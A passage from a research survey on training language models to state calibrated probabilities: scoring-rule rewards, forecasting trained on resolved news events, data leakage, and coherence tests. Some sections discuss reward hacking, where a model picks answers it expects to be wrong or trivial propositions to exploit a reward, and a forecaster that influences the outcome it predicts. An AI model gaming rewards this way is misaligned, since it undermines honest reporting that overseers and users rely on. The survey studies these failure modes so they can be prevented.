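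Several other rewards pass the test but penalize errors in one direction more than the other. One of them, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, gives $c$ for a correct answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 0.7, reporting 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, and reporting 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. With Brier-1, either mistake lowers it by 0.04. In most experiments, models trained with rewards that penalize overconfidence more were less overconfident. For Qwen 2.5 3B on BigMath, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 32 points with the reward for correct answers alone, by 2.4 points with Brier-1 and by 0.5 points with the hybrid.

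On DeepMath, Qwen 2.5 3B was much less accurate under the hybrid (26.4%) than under the reward for correct answers alone (42.4%) or Brier-1 (40.6%). The hybrid is non-hackable, so deliberate failure can't explain the drop. Perhaps it provides too little incentive on hard problems. Raising the chance of being right from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.10 to the expected reward if only correctness counts, 0.03 under Brier-1 and less than 0.02 under the hybrid. Noise in training can easily hide such a small difference.

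### When someone else supplies the proposition

The exploit works only because the model chooses the answer that the program scores for correctness. When a person asks for the probability of "Traffic was worse than usual" given an accident on the highway, the model can't replace the proposition with one that is certainly false. Its expected Brier score is still $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$, but the second term now depends only on the proposition, so the model does best by reporting $p$. The log score is equally safe, and neither score needs a bonus.

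A yes-or-no answer with a confidence is nearly as safe if the program accepts only "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a 70% chance of being right, "yes" with a confidence of 0.7 and "no" with a confidence of 0.3 have the same expected Brier score. The model may therefore give the less likely answer, but a reader can still recover the probability of "yes".

The protection disappears if the model writes its own propositions or chooses which ones to assess, because it can then pick trivial ones. It also disappears if the model can affect the outcome, as in LawZero's example of a footballer who predicts a loss and then plays badly.

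### When reinforcement learning adds something

If the model is given the proposition and answers with a single token, training directly on a proper score is usually simpler than reinforcement learning. The program can compute the score and its gradient exactly, whereas reinforcement learning estimates a similar gradient from random samples.

Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, give a reward for which the two methods agree on average. SanSi is a typed decision model, like Jev. During training, the program samples an option $k$ with the model's own probability $p_k$. The reward is $d_k-p_k$, where $d_k$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The program treats this reward as a fixed number, so the average update is

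$$\sum_k p_k\,(d_k-p_k)\,\nabla\ln p_k=\sum_k(d_k-p_k)\,\nabla p_k=-\nabla\,\tfrac12\sum_k(p_k-d_k)^2$$

The right-hand side is the update that minimizes half the Brier score, summed over the options. The first step uses the identity $p_k\nabla\ln p_k=\nabla p_k$.

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.3 for a kind of proposition that is true 40% of the time, the average reward is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 when the program samples "true" and 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 when it samples "false". Training therefore raises the probability of "true" until it reaches 0.4, where both averages are zero. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, "false" would earn 0.6 on average and "true" 0.4, so training would push the probability of "false" toward 1.

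#### Two direct comparisons

Gan and colleagues compared this method with direct training on the sum of the log and Brier scores. Both versions trained for 1,000 steps, starting with the same 200 steps of direct training. On 10,027 test decisions, accuracy was nearly identical, at 71.7% with reinforcement learning and 72.0% without it.

Reinforcement learning gave a lower ECE than direct training (0.076 against 0.093), but the difference may have little to do with reinforcement learning itself. After the first 200 steps, the reinforcement learning version no longer trained on the log score. A third version, trained directly on the log score alone, had an ECE of 0.104, so calibration improved as the Brier score's share of the training increased. Recalibrating with temperature scaling reduced ECE far more than the choice of training method did, lowering it from 0.093 to 0.026 for the directly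 trained version.

Gan and colleagues removed the deciding facts from some items, so that the best answer was an equal probability for each option. The reinforcement version gave a confident answer to slightly more of these items (21.6%) than the directly trained version did (17.5%).

In the second comparison, reinforcement learning did worse. In *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, Deka (2026) turned biomedical sentence encoders (models for searching medical literature) into typed decision models. One training method was the published recipe behind Laya, the open typed decision model. This recipe adds random noise to the model's logits four times, grades each resulting set of probabilities with proper scoring rules, and moves the logits toward the noise that scored better than average. It combines this with ordinary training on the log score.

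With the same data and schedule, this recipe did 2.5 to 3.0 points worse than the log score alone. Deka attributes most of the drop to dividing the rewards by their standard deviation. The recipe gradually reduces the noise, which brings the rewards closer together, so the division makes the reinforcement part of the update larger and larger. That part became 3.6 to 15 times too large and increasingly outweighed the ordinary training. Comparing each reward with the average of the other three, without the division, recovered most of the lost accuracy. After temperature scaling, none of the training methods was clearly better calibrated than the log score.

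TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's reward, so neither comparison shows how much reinforcement learning contributes to Jev.

#### The danger of dividing by the spread

Standard GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. Gan and colleagues left out this step because, with two options, it removes the information about how wrong the stated probability was.

Suppose a kind of proposition is true 70% of the time and the model gives "true" a probability of 0.9. When a proposition is true, the rewards for "true" and "false" are 0.1 and −0.1, which push the estimate up slightly. When it is false, they are −0.9 and 0.9, which push the estimate down nine times as hard. The downward pushes outweigh the upward ones, so the estimate falls toward 0.7. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes both pushes the same size. The upward push happens 70% of the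 time, so the estimate then climbs toward 1.

Tan and colleagues removed the same step from their training. They cited a 2025 study by Bereket and Leskovec, which found that GRPO makes models overconfident about random outcomes. A proper scoring rule can therefore fail to produce honest probabilities if the training program rescales the rewards.

#### Training the reasoning

Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage when the model reasons before it gives an estimate. Direct training can show the model the right final number, but it needs an example of reasoning that leads to it. With a reward, the model can try several lines of reasoning and learn from the ones that end in better estimates. The RLCR experiment gives some support for this, since removing the written analysis tripled the ECE on HotpotQA. But Damani and colleagues removed it only at test time, from a model that had trained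 with it. A model trained to answer without the analysis might have done better.

Reinforcement learning also keeps the labels for answer confidence up to date, because it grades the current model's answers at every step. This advantage doesn't apply to propositions from outside the model, because their labels don't change as the model learns.

### Separating confidence from accuracy

Rewarding accuracy and calibration together can force a compromise between them. The simplest way to avoid this is to first train the model to answer, then train a separate classifier to judge its answers, as Damani and colleagues did in their comparison. Because the classifier can't change the answers, it can't raise its score by making them worse. But this method requires running a second large model, and the classifier was less well calibrated than RLCR on questions unlike the HotpotQA training data.

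Tan and colleagues describe the confidence reward in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) as the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and point out that this is not a proper score.

How much that matters depends on the smoothing. Suppose the measure were the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the same question. The best report under absolute error is the median of that share. For a question with a 40% chance of success, the median is 0.375, which is close to the true probability. At a 5% chance, about two thirds of the groups of eight contain no correct answer, so the best report is 0. Such a reward could work well for probabilities in the middle of the scale and still train the model to report small ones as 0.

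*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo et al., 2026) rewards a model for a low error rate among the answers it is most confident about, averaged over all possible cutoffs. This measure depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can score well even if all its confidences are far too high.

### Training several answers at once

A single answer with a confidence of 0.4 leaves the other 0.6 unexplained. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to write several different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. For a patient who is feverish and coughing up blood, one response listed tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. For a set of $K$ answers, the reward is

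$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}a_i-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-a_i)^2$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct. Each correct answer earns a full point, and each Brier term has a weight of only $1/K$. With three answers, the best expected reward for one of them is $(2p+p^2)/3$, which rises with $p$, so deliberately wrong answers don't pay. An additional reward discourages the model from repeating an answer.

The table compares this method with ordinary RLCR on medical diagnosis, the modified HotpotQA and short programming tasks. Puri and colleagues sampled the ordinary RLCR model several times to get a set from it.

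| Test | Training | Correct answers per set | Accuracy of one selected answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 |
| Diagnosis | Several answers | 0.77 | 43% | 510 |
| HotpotQA | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA | Several answers | 0.27 | 19% | 622 |
| Programming | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 518 |
| Programming | Several answers | 1.38 | 48% | 251 |

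The new method found more correct answers with fewer than half the tokens. Puri and colleagues also report better calibration of the stated chance that at least one answer in the set is correct.

On diagnosis, however, the first answer was right less often than a single answer from the ordinary RLCR model. This can happen because the reward counts correct answers anywhere in the set and gives no extra credit for putting the best one first. A longer list of plausible diseases may be worth the less accurate first answer to a doctor deciding what to test for.

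In the diagnosis data, several conditions can count as correct for the same patient, so the 0.40 confidence for tuberculosis is an estimate of the chance that the reference list includes it. That differs from the chance that the patient has tuberculosis, which this reward doesn't train the model to estimate.

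## Training on real events after they resolve

News provides an almost endless supply of propositions that the model doesn't choose and whose truth becomes known within days or months. Reinforcement learning can use them without human raters or teacher models, because each estimate can be scored against what happened.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline. A program picks a cutoff date, freezes a collection of dated news articles at that point and generates a yes-or-no question about an event that should be settled later. The model receives the question and articles from before the cutoff, reasons about them and gives a probability. Another language model, the resolver, uses later articles to determine whether the event happened. The reward is the log score, so a probability of 0.7 earns ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happened and ln 0.3 =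 −1.20 if it did not. Training uses GRPO, with four responses to each question.

Training uses events that are already over, so nobody has to wait for their outcomes. If the events happened after the model's pretraining data ends, the model could not have learned the outcomes from that data.

### How much one outcome reveals

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and one response gives 0.7 while another gives 0.6. If the event happens, the first response gets the better Brier score (0.09 against 0.16). If it doesn't, the second gets the better score (0.36 against 0.49). Training therefore favors the worse estimate 30% of the time, and the better estimate wins only on average over many questions.

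It takes about 240 cases to tell whether a kind of event happens 60% or 70% of the time, with a 5% risk of error whichever rate is true. Test sets need many more questions than that, because their estimates are spread over the whole scale. If a tenth of the estimates in a 293-question test are near 0.65, the share of those events that happen has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, offer a less noisy label. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the market price is the better label for rare kinds of event and the outcome is better for common ones. For example, if the true probability is 0.7 and the market is off by 10 percentage points, the average of 21 outcomes is typically about as accurate as the price, and the average of more outcomes is better.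 A model trained only on prices would also have difficulty beating the market. Lee and colleagues describe a compromise from earlier work that accepted any estimate between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome.

### A 14B model against the market

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14B reasoning model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score.

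Some responses contained no readable probability. In training, these got a reward of −1, the same as a response that was certain and wrong, so leaving out the probability was never better than giving one. In the test, they got a Brier score of 0.25, the same as an estimate of 50%. Using that score in training would be risky, because a model that did worse than 0.25 on hard questions could improve its reward by leaving out the probability.

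The best version also trained on 100,000 machine-generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. The table shows the results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price at the same moment | 0.151 | 0.043 |

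A version trained with a modified form of GRPO scored 0.192, but its lead over o1 was not statistically significant.

Turtel and colleagues also simulated one small bet on every question, at the last quoted price plus one cent. The trained model made $52 and o1 made $39, even though the market was more accurate than either. A model can profit from a more accurate market if it is right often enough about the direction of the market's errors. If the questions were independent, luck would typically move the total by about $14, so the profit looks real but the lead over o1 could easily be chance. The simulation assumes that someone would still have traded at the last quoted price.

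### Questions written from the news

*Future-as-Label* used the pipeline to train Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated questions. On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, training improved the Brier score by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, and reduced the calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. The untrained model was a weak baseline, since always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. Qwen3-235B, which is seven times larger, scored 0.211 without this training. On 500 held-out questions from the same generator as the training data, the Brier score improved by 19%, from 0.243 to 0.198.

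Training on yes-or-no questions also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their model, OpenForecaster-8B, mainly on open-ended questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. The model gives one answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. Language models wrote 745,000 questions from about 248,000 news articles, and filtering reduced these to 52,183.

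The RLCR reward, which combines correctness with a Brier term, worked less well here than in the experiments described earlier. The model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near 0 on about 40% of the validation questions. Under RLCR, a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, has an expected reward of only 0.01, barely more than answering "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues added another point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward for that guess to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved without worsening the Brier score.

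The test set had 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, taken from five news outlets that had not supplied training questions. The model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, but some other large models were more accurate. Training on open questions alone didn't improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the final training also included 2,000 of those.

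### Training the research as well

These models all received articles that a program had chosen for them. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents AlphaBet, which trains a model to do its own research. The model searches a news archive, reads articles, runs calculations and then gives a probability for each possible outcome. It repeats this on several dates before the event, using only articles published by each date, and every forecast is graded against the eventual outcome.

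Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, with 3,965 combinations of event and date. They tested it on events from March to May 2026 in two benchmarks, Forecast-Dojo (230 events) and FutureX (343 events). Their Brier scores sum the errors for all options, so they cannot be compared with the scores above.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 0.680 |
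| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, OpenForecaster's training method | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Training with OpenForecaster's method made forecasts worse on Forecast-Dojo. The trained model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, probably because its training had supplied the articles. AlphaBet did better, but on Forecast-Dojo the probability it assigned to the true outcome was typically only about two thirds of what human forecasters assigned as a group.

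AlphaBet improved mostly by making better estimates from the articles it read, and less by finding better articles. Ye and colleagues gave fixed sets of articles to several models that couldn't search. Each model's Brier score was 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles AlphaBet had found than with those the untrained model had found. When AlphaBet and the untrained model read the same articles, AlphaBet's score was better by about 0.06.

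Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event was settled, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Carrying a notebook from one date to the next didn't help, perhaps because the model wasn't rewarded for notes that improved later forecasts.

### Leaked outcomes

The answer can leak into the question. In OpenForecaster's data, more than 40% of the questions that passed the first filters contained the exact answer in their text. Training without removing these leaks made the model worse at forecasting. After rewriting removed the leaks, training on 10,000 fully filtered questions gave better results than training on 30,000 with no other filtering.

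Retrieved articles can leak the answer too. Outlets update old pages, and a search engine's ranking can reflect later events. Chandak and colleagues therefore used monthly snapshots of the news and retrieved articles only up to a month before each event was due to resolve.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a researcher collects settled questions in June, including some that ask whether an event will happen by December. If the event hasn't happened, the question is still open and the researcher leaves it out, so nearly all the December questions in the dataset have the answer "yes". Turtel, Franklin and colleagues avoided this by testing only on questions originally due to close before they built the dataset.

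Finally, the model may remember the event from pretraining. *Future-as-Label* says that all its training events came after Qwen3's knowledge cutoff. But Chandak and colleagues point out that Qwen3 has no official cutoff date. Its weights came out in April 2025, after the last training forecasts and possibly after some of the test events. The untrained model's score of 0.247 suggests that it remembered little about the Metaculus questions. AlphaBet's training events all happened after the release of GLM-4.5-Air, so the model could not have remembered them from pretraining.

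### Drift to 0 and 1

With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the 14B model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, its forecast was 0.000 for whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, and its output described the chance as "almost zero". The share of these extreme forecasts fell to 7.9% when Turtel, Franklin and colleagues stopped dividing rewards by their standard deviation.

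Ye and colleagues extended Bereket and Leskovec's analysis of this division from two outcomes to any number. If outcome $k$ has probability $q_k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rewards when $k$ happens, then for large groups of responses the update moves the estimates towards

$$\tilde q_k=\frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}$$

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8, and half the responses estimate it at 0.85 and half at 0.95. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.0225 and 0.0025, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If it doesn't, they are 0.7225 and 0.9025, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Dividing by the standard deviation moves the target from 0.8 to 0.97. In AlphaBet's training, this division worsened both the Brier and log scores but hardly changed how often the option rated most likely was correct.

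Repeating questions causes a similar drift, because a model that trains on the same event several times can learn its outcome. The 14B model therefore trained on each question only once, in chronological order. Lee and colleagues warn that estimates near 0 or 1 on training questions may mean the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

### Unrepresentative questions and a simpler alternative

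According to Chandak and colleagues, Polymarket has many questions about cryptocurrency prices, Metaculus about technology, and Kalshi, another prediction market, about sports. They add that all such platforms have too many questions about US politics. Questions written from the news cover more subjects, but only those that journalists report on. Training data from a short period can also mislead a model. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to predict economic indicators during a boom and then has to forecast a recession.

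*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well outcome training carries over to other questions. It compares outcome training with a calibrator, a separate 1B language model that takes a question and another model's estimate and outputs a corrected estimate. Unlike temperature scaling, the calibrator can correct the same estimate differently for different questions.

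The calibrator outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, and the mean of that distribution is the corrected estimate. Training scores only the mean against outcomes, using the log score, but compares the whole distribution with the spread of human forecasts. Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. They tested it on 1,614 later questions from the same platforms and on 3,208 from Kalshi.

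| Model and method | Brier score, same platforms | ECE, same platforms | Brier score, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-32B, isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-32B, Future-as-Label | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |
| Qwen3-32B, calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
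| Qwen3-8B, isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.258 | 0.152 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-8B, calibrator | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.235 | 0.061 |

On Kalshi, Future-as-Label did worse than both its base model and a constant answer of 0.5, while OpenForecaster still improved on its base model. Isotonic regression matched Future-as-Label on the first test but also failed to transfer. Simpler corrections may be safer. *CHAIN* (2026) proposes a different way to calibrate forecasts and compares it with six standard corrections. Temperature scaling, which fits only one number, was the best of the six.

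Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) say in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that the calibrator outperforms forecasting-specific fine-tuning. The Brier scores support this, but the calibrator had an advantage because it was trained on questions from the same platforms as the first test. On that test, it scored 0.140 even without another model's estimate, better than Claude Sonnet 4's uncorrected estimates (0.146). The wording of a question evidently reveals a lot about how such questions tend to turn out. Xu and colleagues call for a comparison with equal data and computing power.

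The calibrator also improved the Brier scores of the two specialized models, to 0.132 for Future-as-Label and 0.136 for OpenForecaster. Each score is only 0.001 better than that of the corresponding untrained model with the calibrator. On these questions, therefore, a much smaller model correcting the forecasts afterwards could provide most of the improvement in Brier score that came from outcome training.

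### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can influence the event it is about. If a widely trusted model gives a bank a 30% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and make failure more likely. Xu and colleagues report that existing evaluations haven't yet established such effects, partly because some only simulate trading on past prices. Training on events that are already over avoids the incentive in LawZero's footballer example, because nothing the model writes can change them.

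### What forecasters represent but don't state

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's internal activations whether its forecast would be correct. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting, on OpenForecaster's test questions. The probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time.

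The probe was no better than the written confidence at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758. For this model, recalibrating the written confidence might therefore have worked as well as the probe. The evidence that a probe can find information missing from the written confidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, which had no special forecasting training. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.783, against 0.691 for its written confidence, and the probe remained better after Sarfati and colleagues removed responses whose reasoning had already stated a probability.

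They also tested how much the written reasoning matters by making a 32B version answer immediately. On 67% of the questions, it gave the same answer as it usually did after reasoning, with nearly the same confidence. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

The reasoning also doesn't always show everything that influenced a forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the 8B model's prompt. In 460 cases, this changed the stated probability by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those, the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. Some of these shifts in probability may also be due to chance, since each probability was an average of only three responses. When the researchers inserted a misleading article instead, the model usually adopted its claim and cited it.

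### Questions with a condition

A question such as "If the central bank raises rates in March, will unemployment exceed 5% by December?" depends on something that may never happen. The simplest rule is to cancel the question if the condition fails. Let $x$ be 1 if the condition is met and 0 if not, let $y$ be the outcome and $q$ the estimate. The score is then $x(q-y)^2$, and its expected value is

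$$P(x=1)\,\big[(q-r)^2+r(1-r)\big]$$

where $r$ is the probability of the outcome given the condition. The best report is $q=r$, however unlikely the condition is. Counting a failed condition as "no" would change the best report. If the condition has a probability of 0.1 and $r$ is 0.7, the forecaster would do best by saying 0.07.

Canceling questions whose condition doesn't occur discards most of them when the condition is unlikely. If the condition has a probability of 0.1, getting the 240 cases needed to tell 0.6 from 0.7 takes about 2,400 questions. Another method is to ask for the probability of the condition and the probability that both events happen, then divide the second by the first. This uses every question, but if the answers are 0.10 and 0.07, an error of one percentage point in the second changes the result from 0.7 to 0.6 or 0.8.

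The training projects above ask about events without such conditions. Xu and colleagues list two benchmarks with counterfactual events, SocietyBench and ForecastBench-Sim. ForecastBench-Sim uses a simulated world, where a program could in principle make the condition true and observe the result. It isn't clear whether skill in a simulated world carries over to the real one.

### Where forecasting stands

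*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Those two figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could have a true lead of about 6 points. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, the season analyzed in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). In the summer's individual ranking, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

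In another Metaculus contest, the Summer Cup, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

The claim of parity is more disputed on ForecastBench, a benchmark whose questions are still open when forecasters answer them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* rests on human forecasts from 2024, which the institute extrapolated to newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The institute acknowledged that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect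 new forecasts from superforecasters in fall 2026.

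## Testing whether the probabilities fit together

Many forecasts take years to resolve, and nobody will ever record the outcomes of most everyday propositions. Even without these outcomes as labels, researchers can check whether a model's estimates are coherent, meaning that its estimates for logically related propositions obey the rules of probability.

### The sure loss

Suppose a system gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, and will buy or sell bets at those prices. It will pay 0.7 for a bet that returns 1 if the claim is true, and 0.6 for a bet that returns 1 if the claim is false. It pays 1.3 in total and gets back 1, so it loses 0.3 whether or not the claim is true. If its estimates were 0.4 and 0.3, it would sell the two bets for a total of 0.7 and have to pay out 1, again losing 0.3.

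A set of bets like this is known as a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when no probability distribution fits all the estimates. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked:

$$\ell(p)=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_i b_i\,(\omega_i-p_i)$$

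Here $p_i$ is the model's estimate for proposition $i$, and $b_i$ is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against it. In each possible outcome $\omega$, $\omega_i$ is 1 if proposition $i$ is true and 0 if not. For estimates of 0.7 and 0.6, the bettor stakes half a unit against each proposition and makes 0.15. The profit also measures how far the estimates are from being coherent, since lowering each by 0.15 gives 0.55 and 0.45, which are coherent.

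Incoherent probabilities can do harm even when nobody bets on them. For example, a program that accepts any statement with a probability above 0.5 would accept both this claim and its negation.

### The rules

The table lists the rules that researchers test most often, with examples from the highway accident. In these examples, traffic can be worse than usual, about the same or lighter.

| Rule | In symbols | Example |
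|---|---|---|
| Negation | $P(A)+P(\neg A)=1$ | If "worse" has 0.80, "not worse" must have 0.20. |
| Exhaustive options | $\sum_k P(A_k)=1$ | "Worse", "the same" and "lighter" could have 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. |
| Disjunction, for options that exclude each other | $P(A\vee B)=P(A)+P(B)$ | "The same or lighter" must have 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. |
| Monotonicity | $P(A)\le P(B)$ if $A$ implies $B$ | "Lighter" can't be more probable than "not worse". |
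| Agreement between formats | $P_{\text{yes/no}}(A)=P_{\text{choice}}(A)$ | "Worse" must have 0.80 both in a yes-or-no question and as one of three options. |
| Total probability | $P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$ | A lane is closed with probability 0.5. "Worse" has 0.95 if it is and 0.65 if it isn't, so it must have 0.80 overall. |

### Early tests

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, such as cold weather and rainy weather in England. All four models' estimates broke the rules of probability in much the same way as people's do, though the larger models' estimates broke them less.

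One explanation for the human pattern is that people pull every estimate toward 0.5. Suppose someone whose underlying probability is $p$ reports $0.1+0.8p$. If $A$ has a probability of 0.3 and "$B$ but not $A$" has a probability of 0.2, then "$A$ or $B$" has a probability of 0.5. The person reports 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the estimates for the two parts add up to 0.60, more than the 0.50 reported for the whole. The same person passes the negation test, because the reports of 0.34 for $A$ and 0.66 for "not $A$" sum to 1. Checking negation alone would not detect this incoherence.

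Researchers also proposed coherence as a way to evaluate forecasters before any outcomes are known. Fluri and colleagues had found in 2023 that GPT-4's forecasts failed simple checks such as negation. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this to ten rules, including $P(A)\,P(B\mid A)=P(A\wedge B)$. Their main measure is again a guaranteed profit, but from a market whose payoffs follow the log score. For estimates $p$ and $q$ of a claim and its negation, it is

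$$-2\ln\!\Big(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\Big)$$

This formula weights errors more heavily near 0 and 1. The estimates 0.5 and 0.6 sum to 1.1, and 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9. Both sums are off by 0.1, but the formula gives 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

Forecasters with smaller violations tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, especially those about conditional probabilities, but weak for others. These correlations are across different forecasters, so they may only mean that stronger models are both more coherent and more accurate. They don't show that making a given model more coherent would make it more accurate.

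### GPT-5 and later models

Newer models can do far better on negation. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 78 questions about the 2020 US election that people had answered in an earlier study. The sum of the probabilities that Trump would win a state and that Biden would win it differed from 1 by an average of 0.248 for people and 0.00004 for GPT-5.

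However, GPT-5 had access to its last seven answers, and each session began with the six questions about single states, so it could calculate Biden's probability by subtracting Trump's from 1. It did less well on combined events. It rated "A and B" as more probable than A or B alone in 18.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for people.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate session, so the models could not see their earlier answers. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to a small loss, 0.3833 to a small gain and 0.8167 to either one. The first two sum to 0.7833, which is less than 0.8167, so a bettor could buy the two separate bets at those prices, sell the combined bet and make a guaranteed profit of 0.011 per unit staked.

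The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of about 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Daily returns are hard to predict, so accuracy could differ little between models. The rankings by guaranteed profit and by Brier score still agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91.

Even GPT-OSS-120B's estimates were easy to disturb. Adding a note that the user's "gut says the probability is around 70%" greatly increased their incoherence, probably because the note pulled the estimates for an event and its complement in the same direction. A remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% also had a significant effect. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions about a stock in one session, the incoherence almost disappeared, so the model can evidently make its estimates fit together when the related questions appear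 together.

### A set of ten linked questions

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested several rules at once on Jev, the hosted model that returns only probabilities, and on Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. They used 160 items, 100 from ChaosNLI and 60 from a set of biomedical research questions. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item. For each label, they asked each model whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. In a tenth question, they asked the model to choose among all three.

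The table gives the results for the 480 negation pairs, one for each label of each item. Li and colleagues read Qwen's estimates both as written numbers and as probabilities of the first answer token.

| Negation pairs | Jev | Qwen, written numbers | Qwen, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.293 |
| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 66.5% |
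| Pairs with "yes" to both questions | 31 | 47 | 4 |
| Pairs with "no" to both questions | 1 | 10 | 196 |

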